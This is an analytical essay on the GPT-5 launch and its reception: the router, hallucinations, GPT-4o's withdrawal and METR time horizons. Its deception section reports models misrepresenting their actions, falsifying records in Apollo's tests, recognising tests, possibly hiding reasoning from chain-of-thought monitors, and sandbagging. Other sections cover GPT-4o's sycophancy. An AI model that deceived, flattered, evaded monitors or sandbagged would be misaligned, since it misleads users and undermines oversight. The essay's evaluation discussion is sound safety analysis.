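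OpenAI released a fast model for most questions, GPT-5-Thinking for harder ones and GPT-5-Pro for people willing to wait, along with a router that chose between the first two. Mowshowitz's verdict was "good, but not great". In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he judged GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro to be substantial upgrades over o3 and o3-Pro. He thought the fast model was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. For questions worth a few minutes' wait, he now went to GPT-5-Thinking first and used Claude Opus 4.1 for a second opinion.

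Mowshowitz rejected an OpenAI employee's claim that GPT-5 was far better than Opus 4.1 at software engineering. OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, using its own tools and leaving out 23 of the 500 problems. When the research group Epoch AI ran the test, GPT-5 at medium effort got 59% and Opus 4.1 got 63%. Mowshowitz had been too busy to write any code since before Opus 4, so he left the choice of coding model to his readers. He also praised GPT-5-Thinking's prose, though he admitted he almost never asks a model to write for him.

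### Fewer false statements

Mowshowitz thought the most important gain was the fall in hallucinations. He guessed that it accounted for most of the practical improvement, and perhaps all of it on some benchmarks. o3 had been making things up for months, and he thought a similar model that mostly didn't was a great product.

OpenAI's figures support Mowshowitz's view for ordinary use. On typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search available, GPT-5-Thinking's factual claims were 65% less likely than o3's to contain an error, and its responses were 78% less likely to contain at least one major error. Another model graded the responses. It agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time, although OpenAI found that the grader was usually right when they disagreed.

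The gain mostly disappears on SimpleQA without web search. GPT-5-Thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. (OpenAI had retested o3, so its scores differ a little from April's.) Mowshowitz questioned the test, but the result makes sense if the model still guesses when it has to recall an obscure fact.

The smaller GPT-5-Thinking-mini, by contrast, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer about half. It got no more right than o4-mini, which had declined about 1%. That fits the theory that o3 and o4-mini guessed because their training had rewarded guessing.

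### Measuring deception

OpenAI calls an answer deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The company ran an automated monitor over the chains of thought from a large set of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of GPT-5-Thinking's.

Mowshowitz didn't put much trust in the 2.1%, because OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at only 81% and its recall at 84%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are deceptive. Recall is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor catches. False alarms make the measured rate too high and missed cases make it too low, so the two errors work against each other. Multiplying by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the missed cases:

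2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

If OpenAI's two figures hold for ordinary conversations, the estimate barely changes. But they may not, because OpenAI measured them on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. Precision falls when deception is rarer, because there are fewer real cases among the false alarms. If the 81% precision was correct for o3's traffic, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of o3's honest responses. At the same false-alarm rate, nearly half of the flags on GPT-5-Thinking would be mistakes, and its true rate of deception would be about 1.4%, against 4.6% for o3. Mowshowitz was right that the number is shaky, but this kind of error would make GPT-5-Thinking's improvement look smaller than it was.

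Lower recall would be more worrying, because it could mean that GPT-5-Thinking had learned to keep its deceptive plans out of its chain of thought, where the monitor would catch them. Mowshowitz's argument about concealment gives reason to suspect this, but the available evidence is mostly reassuring. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. In tests that OpenAI added to the system card in April 2026, GPT-5-Thinking's chain of thought was on average more useful to a monitor than o3's. However, METR found some passages of reasoning it couldn't easily interpret.

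His second objection was that OpenAI had trained the model on the kinds of cases it then used to test it. The company had given GPT-5-Thinking impossible coding tasks, broken tools and requests with something missing, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do what the user asked. Mowshowitz suspected that the model would still be deceptive and would only have learned to behave in those situations. The results below are the share of responses that were deceptive, or the share of test runs in Apollo's case.

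| Setting | o3 | GPT-5-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Typical ChatGPT conversations (flagged) | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests | 8% | 4% |

The rate fell by 64% to 90% in the first three settings, which closely resemble the training, and by roughly half in the other two. On AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, GPT-5-Thinking recognised 53% of them, a fairly small gain over o3's 44%. So some of the honesty carried over to other situations, but much less than you would expect from the most impressive figures.

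Apollo designed its tests to tempt models into deception, so its 4% figure doesn't describe normal use. The rate depended heavily on the instructions. In a test about falsifying records, GPT-5-Thinking misbehaved 3.4% of the time when it had an ordinary goal and 20.7% when the prompt made that goal its only measure of success. A version trained only to be helpful deceived in 28% of runs across Apollo's tests. Mowshowitz thought this figure worth remembering because, under current methods, developers have to create such a version before they can make a safer one.

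The model also sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Apollo found that it mentioned this less often in the runs where it deceived, which is weak evidence that it behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. METR saw it correctly name the METR task it was working on. Mowshowitz concluded that sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, would become inevitable once a model was able to do it and stood to gain. METR thought GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to be able to sandbag.

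### How large an advance it was

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

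The result was close to what forecasters expected. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes from past trends. He kept his median date for AGI at 2033, but thought the result was strong evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning would soon produce extremely fast progress. He argued that if it would, GPT-5 should have been a leap.

Mowshowitz agreed, calling GPT-5 strong evidence against very rapid scenarios but only weak evidence for slower progress in general. He was also pleased that OpenAI had given people more mundane utility without adding much underlying capability, which in his view could eventually kill everyone. But he warned that GPT-5 was not OpenAI's most intelligent model. Altman said the company could release much smarter ones.

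The Financial Times went further, asking whether AI was "hitting a wall". It quoted Marcus, who called GPT-5 the central icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling and said the attempt had failed. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told the paper that people had expected something totally new and hadn't got it. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, said AI companies were coming to accept that they were building infrastructure for products.

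Marcus's argument works only if GPT-5 was a serious attempt at scaling, and it probably wasn't. Wildeford judged from GPT-5's speed that OpenAI had built it on something smaller than GPT-4.5, and he doubted the company yet had the computing power for a model ten times larger. Altman said OpenAI could have made another giant model but was short of chips, so it made one that was cheaper to run. GPT-4.5 would have been a better example for Marcus. Wildeford said he was still confused about whether bigger pre-training runs were worth the cost, and Mowshowitz thought it was wise to be confused about that.

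### The "Reverse DeepSeek Moment"

In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz tried to explain why so many people had misjudged GPT-5. In January, a misleadingly low cost estimate, a popular app and good timing had made DeepSeek's r1 look better than it was. He argued that the same forces worked against OpenAI in August. The launch went badly, and many people judged GPT-5 by its fast model. The name also led people to compare it with GPT-4, but o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the progress since then.

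Mowshowitz worried most that officials in Washington were rapidly deciding that GPT-5 had failed and that they could stop thinking about AGI. His evidence was thin. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, reported that many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. The Financial Times cited unnamed analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to promoting American chips and models. But Mowshowitz pointed out that the administration had chosen those priorities months earlier, and he called GPT-5 merely its latest talking point. At most, then, the launch gave officials another argument for a policy they already wanted.

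His argument about the technology has held up much better. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, and called it on trend. The following January, METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with more tasks, including twice as many long ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, with a range of 117 to 480. o3's rose only from 94 to 121, so the step between the two models was larger than it had looked in August. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 320 minutes. Since 2023, horizons had doubled about every 131 days on the new estimates, compared with 165 on the old ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, though it predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons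 above 16 hours.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that progress had stalled in August 2025, though Marcus could still raise objections. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier jobs. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

Mowshowitz also advised readers to worry somewhat less about the next several years and to push back their median date for AGI a little. METR's faster doubling time suggests an earlier date instead. Even allowing for a later slowdown, *METR Time Horizons* took the current pace as a sign that AGI could be close, with a median of three years. If that is right, Mowshowitz adjusted in the wrong direction. But the post relied on estimates that METR did not release until January 2026, so they were unavailable in August 2025.

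## The GPT-5 launch: the router, the return of GPT-4o and the move to GPT-5.1

Mowshowitz had trouble sorting the reactions to GPT-5 because he often couldn't tell which model people were reacting to, and many of them couldn't tell either. OpenAI had removed the older models from the menu and put its fast model and GPT-5-Thinking behind one name, with a router choosing between them.

### How the router chose a model

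The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, how complex the request was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for effort, such as by writing "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models manually, which answers they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. Once users reached their usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. OpenAI planned to eventually merge the system into a single model.

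The router was broken for hours on launch day. Altman said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and that OpenAI was adjusting how the router made its decisions.

Even when the router worked, it was erratic. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access, found that it treated one of his test problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. A wrong choice mattered a lot because the models differed so much in quality. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, Mollick complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model might even switch during a conversation. On the Artificial Analysis rankings, GPT-5 came first at its high reasoning setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal one.

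At first ChatGPT didn't show which model had answered. Mowshowitz pointed out that a user who got a bad answer couldn't know whether GPT-5 had failed or the router had picked the wrong model. OpenAI fixed this quickly. By 9 August users could check which model had handled a message, and paying users could pick GPT-5-Thinking or GPT-5-Pro from the main menu.

OpenAI also made mistakes in the launch livestream. It showed charts with obvious errors, including a chart about deception. The first demonstration, a simple game, let players jump in mid-air indefinitely. Soon after presenting GPT-5's lower hallucination rate, the company showed an example that repeated a common misconception about how wings produce lift. Mowshowitz compared the mistakes to the brown M&Ms that the rock band Van Halen's contract banned backstage, which let the band check whether a venue had read the rest of the contract.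 He said such mistakes did not bode well for the day OpenAI has to release something dangerous. Bad slides are weak evidence about safety work, but the broken router was a fault in the product itself.

### Who should do the choosing

Mowshowitz expected the router to keep disappointing him even after OpenAI repaired it. GPT-5-Thinking uses more computing power than the fast model, so OpenAI has a reason to send people to the fast one. He also doubted that any automatic system could detect whether he wanted a quick answer or a careful one.

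The incentive is real, but OpenAI's account of the training suggests that users' choices can work against it. If users often switch from the router's choice to GPT-5-Thinking, the router should learn to choose that model more often. But this correction depends on users who know they can switch, and they need the router least.

Altman's figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced, also count against the simplest version of the argument. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% after the launch, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. So OpenAI was giving expensive reasoning answers to far more people. But the figures don't show how many hard questions still went to the fast model, and some of the Plus increase must have come from people choosing GPT-5-Thinking themselves. OpenAI could be spending more on reasoning than it used to, but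 still less than its users would like.

Mollick argued for automatic model selection because he had met a surprising number of people who had never seen what AI could do. They were stuck on GPT-4o and didn't know which of the confusingly named alternatives was better. Altman's figures support his argument, since even among people paying $20 a month, 93% had not been using a reasoning model on a given day. Mollick also liked that GPT-5 did things without being asked. When he requested a business idea, it also gave him draft web pages, LinkedIn copy and simple financial projections, which he judged would have taken a team of MBAs a couple of hours. Mowshowitz wondered why anyone should assume that Mollick wanted all that.

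Mowshowitz agreed that the router helped people who had never opened the model menu, but it did much less for him. It couldn't send a question to Deep Research or to Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user, and it couldn't send one to Claude or Gemini. Before August he could also leave ChatGPT on o3 for everything, but now he had to choose a model each time. GPT-5-Thinking was slow on easy questions because OpenAI was relying on the router to send those to other models. He compared this to Master of Orion 3, a strategy game whose designers built it around automation and then gave in to players who wanted control, leaving them to manage by hand many things that weren't designed for it.

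Mollick also advised serious users to pay and pick the model themselves. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Mowshowitz's summary, wanted OpenAI to keep the menu as simple as possible and choose the model silently, even for most subscribers on the $20 plan, and to accept that this would annoy a few experts. The summary is hostile, since Mowshowitz thought Thompson was treating ChatGPT as an advertising business and ignoring where AI was heading. But Mowshowitz conceded that Thompson might be right about the default. He had come to like hiding complicated options in the settings, which is roughly what OpenAI did that week.

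Usage limits caused a separate dispute. OpenAI at first allowed Plus subscribers 200 Thinking messages a week. This gave them less reasoning for their money than before, with no assurance that the cut was temporary. OpenAI doubled the limit after the rollout and then raised it to 3,000, with a mini version to fall back on. Mowshowitz had never come close to using 3,000 in a week and considered the matter closed.

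### GPT-4o's flattery, removal and return

The fight over GPT-4o began on 25 April 2025, when Altman announced an update that he said would improve the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon found that it praised nearly anything. It called one user's plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius, according to Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us*. Two days after the announcement, Altman admitted that the personality had become "too sycophant-y and annoying". By the end of the month OpenAI had withdrawn the update, explaining in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found this explanation rather thin, though he was delighted with the much longer one that followed. Two weeks after the update, Futurism saw little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything.

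In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the other older models without warning. Thousands of people complained on Reddit. One furious post got 5,400 likes and 3,000 comments in twelve hours, and when OpenAI's staff took questions there, most participants begged for GPT-4o back. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon received many private messages asking for the same thing, and could tell that GPT-4o had written a lot of them. Altman conceded that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of the model's qualities. OpenAI restored it for anyone paying at least $20 a month and promised to make GPT-5 warmer.

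Mowshowitz would have preferred OpenAI to hold firm, at least in theory, because he considers GPT-4o "pretty toxic", but he accepted that it had little choice after such a reaction. He was more worried that the reaction had surprised the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought that if OpenAI had made real progress against flattery, an uproar like this would be expected. He warned other companies against wanting users this devoted, since those users had grown attached to a model that OpenAI planned to retire within months.

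Some users said they wanted GPT-4o back for reasons other than flattery. One Reddit poster said it was better at creative work. Mowshowitz answered "Uh huh" and noted that the chats people linked to were full of lines such as "I lost my only friend overnight". A user called Moll said GPT-4o had calmed them during rocket attacks. Others disliked GPT-5's short answers, which sometimes left out important information.

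That was too dismissive. Someone can be attached to a model, even unhealthily, without wanting it to praise them, and losing a tool overnight is a fair complaint in itself. Mowshowitz's own list of causes included the lack of warning and GPT-5's curtness. In an online test comparing answers from the two models, he chose GPT-5's 11 times and GPT-4o's 9 times. He found many of the pairs nearly identical and usually hated both answers. He later pointed out that use of OpenAI's models went up after the launch despite the anger.

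Concerns about GPT-4o grew over the autumn. In August the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, had sued OpenAI and Altman. In November Fortune (2025) reported on further lawsuits, in which a lawyer for the plaintiffs accused the company of designing GPT-4o to "emotionally entangle users" and releasing it without the safeguards users needed. That month OpenAI's staff said on Reddit that the model was too psychologically risky to keep in its old form. Mowshowitz agreed on ethical and business grounds in *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery). A version of GPT-4o was still available in December.

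### How much less GPT-5 flattered people

OpenAI measured sycophancy on a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT traffic. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and GPT-5-Thinking 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI had graded answers for it and used the grade as a reward in training. Mowshowitz expected this to cause trouble in the long run because the model may learn to flatter people in ways they don't notice. He distrusts penalties for cheating for a similar reason. He observed that people also learn to flatter subtly, which makes flattery more dangerous. For the moment, he thought subtler flattery was a large improvement on GPT-4o's.

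A small outside test gives a less impressive picture than OpenAI's scores. Wyatt Walls, who often tests new models, took a fake proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and asked several models to rate it out of ten, five times each, with reasoning turned off. The average scores appeared in Mowshowitz's review:

| Model | Average rating of the fake proof |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 |
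| GPT-5 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 |

GPT-5's rating was 28% lower than GPT-4o's, while its score on OpenAI's test was 64% lower. The two scales measure different things, and a model might overrate a proof because it can't follow the mathematics. Still, GPT-5 improved less on the task that OpenAI probably hadn't trained for, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's worry. The gap to Claude also suggests that OpenAI had plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5-Thinking did better when Walls tried it and reported serious errors in the proof. Mowshowitz advised people to use that model whenever flattery would matter.

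### Routing sensitive conversations

In August, Mowshowitz noticed in the system card that GPT-5-Thinking was very good at handling messages about self-harm, and suggested that OpenAI send all such messages to it. In September, OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. The router had previously chosen a model based on the difficulty of a question, but now it could also switch models when a user had deliberately picked GPT-4o.

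By November this was one of the main complaints from the model's fans. OpenAI's staff admitted that the safeguards were catching too many harmless conversations, but said they preferred that to missing dangerous ones and would keep the routing. They expected it to improve once ChatGPT could tell adults from minors. Mowshowitz supported the aim but thought OpenAI kept botching the execution. He also warned against mistaking the loudest users for the majority.

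OpenAI's test results suggest that its work that autumn made a real difference. GPT-5's handling of potentially unsafe conversations changed far more between mid-August and early October than with the move to GPT-5.1. On mental health and emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 did somewhat worse than the October version of GPT-5 but much better than the August one.

### GPT-5.1: better at following instructions, more flattering

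OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 at the same price as GPT-5. This time it gave paying users three months before withdrawing the old model. Mowshowitz considered GPT-5.1 an incremental upgrade with about the same intelligence. He was most positive about how it handled custom instructions, the standing preferences users can give ChatGPT. Altman was pleased that the model would finally stop using em dashes when told to. One user reported that it now obeyed an instruction not to act as an echo chamber, and Mowshowitz had a similar experience. Gwern asked whether OpenAI had solved the underlying problem or only removed the most useful sign of machine writing. Mowshowitz accepted the point and decided, on reflection, that he loved the AI em dash because it made machine writing so easy to spot.

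OpenAI had promised that GPT-5.1 would be warmer, and as an example it published the model's reply to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting and worried about looking like an idiot. The reply sensibly said that people barely notice such things, but it then praised the person's competence for staying in the meeting and said that small mishaps make people more likeable. Mowshowitz found this outright problematic, and thought it a very bad sign that OpenAI had presumably chosen the example as one of its best. Several users told him that the flattery had returned. He had seen little of it himself, which he attributed to his custom instructions.

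Others liked the change, including some who found GPT-5-Thinking too dry to talk to. GPT-5.1 also didn't always flatter users. After one man had worked out a business idea with it, it persuaded him that he would be miserable running such a business. But GPT-4o's most committed fans were unhappy with the new model too. They accused it of censorship and therapy-speak, and at least one objected to losing GPT-5, which that person hadn't liked either. In August Altman had said that no single model suits everyone and had promised more customisation. GPT-5.1 came with more preset personalities, including Professional, Candid and Quirky. Mowshowitz was keener on an experiment with separate controls for warmth and emoji.

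Early users reported better routing in GPT-5.1, but the system was harder to explain. The fast model, now called Instant, could think before answering when needed. GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted how long it thought, and Auto still chose between the two. Willison found this more confusing than the old arrangement. Mowshowitz asked what Auto was for if Instant could already think when needed. He also observed that Thinking had become "more of a router", which was good only if it chose well. Eleanor Berger, who had tried the same writing task on several models, called the control of thinking effort the big improvement, and another user said the router was starting to work. If they were right, OpenAI had dealt with much of Mowshowitz's August complaint that GPT-5-Thinking didn't answer quickly when it should.

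### The Codex models and GPT-5.2

OpenAI also released separate models for programmers. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for its Codex coding tools, came out on 15 September, according to Willison (2025). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November, and OpenAI recommended it only for coding agents. Willison remarked that GPT-5 was supposed to have put an end to confusing model names.

Mowshowitz judged Codex-Max a modest upgrade, on little evidence, because almost nobody had posted about it unprompted. He was more interested in its conflicting safety results. In OpenAI's own hacking exercises, Codex-Max succeeded 76% of the time, up from 50% for GPT-5-Codex. But Irregular, an outside security firm, found no improvement over GPT-5. In its tests, Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. OpenAI published both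 sets of results without explaining the difference, which he found bizarre.

GPT-5.2 arrived on 11 December, ten days after OpenAI reportedly declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini 3 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*). OpenAI aimed it at professional work. Its main evidence that the model suited such work was GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, on which GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. When Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test, GPT-5.2 was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz recommended GPT-5.2 for hard coding, difficult reasoning and plain facts, and Opus 4.5 for most other things.

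This time users had the opposite complaint, calling GPT-5.2 corporate, boring, nitpicky and sometimes hostile. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, ranked it level with Opus 4.5 as the least sycophantic of the models he compared, ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and far ahead of the April GPT-4o. Mowshowitz suspected that people disliked it partly because it flattered them less, and he doubted that OpenAI could keep flattery low. That seems a reasonable fear given what happened in August. GPT-5.2 also followed instructions well. Matt Shumer, who had tested it for two weeks, asked it for 50 plot ideas before it chose one, and it produced all 50, while most models stop at about ten.

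Slow thinking was a problem again with GPT-5.2. One user waited seven minutes for it to extract 1,000 words from a PDF, and another returned to GPT-5.1 for general questions because it was faster. Some evidence also supported Mowshowitz's suspicion that OpenAI was fixing dishonesty mainly in the situations it trained for. GPT-5.2 was less deceptive than its predecessor on prompts like those in ordinary ChatGPT use, but it did worse on several artificial tests, such as questions about missing images. OpenAI attributed part of this to prompts that demanded a strict format, like a single whole number, which left the model no way to say that it couldn't see an image. Mowshowitz accepted this excuse but still thought the model's underlying tendency to deceive had got modestly worse.

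The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time before the release. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, denied that the company had brought the date forward, and Shumer had been using the model since 25 November. Mowshowitz saw no sign of recklessness. He was more worried about the pace, because he doubted that a company releasing a new model every month could give each one proper safety attention.

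His preference on tone was the same in his 2026 review, *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. He reported that the model pushed back strongly, sometimes where he thought it was wrong, and said he preferred that to the alternative. He hadn't noticed much personality in it and still got more joy from Claude.
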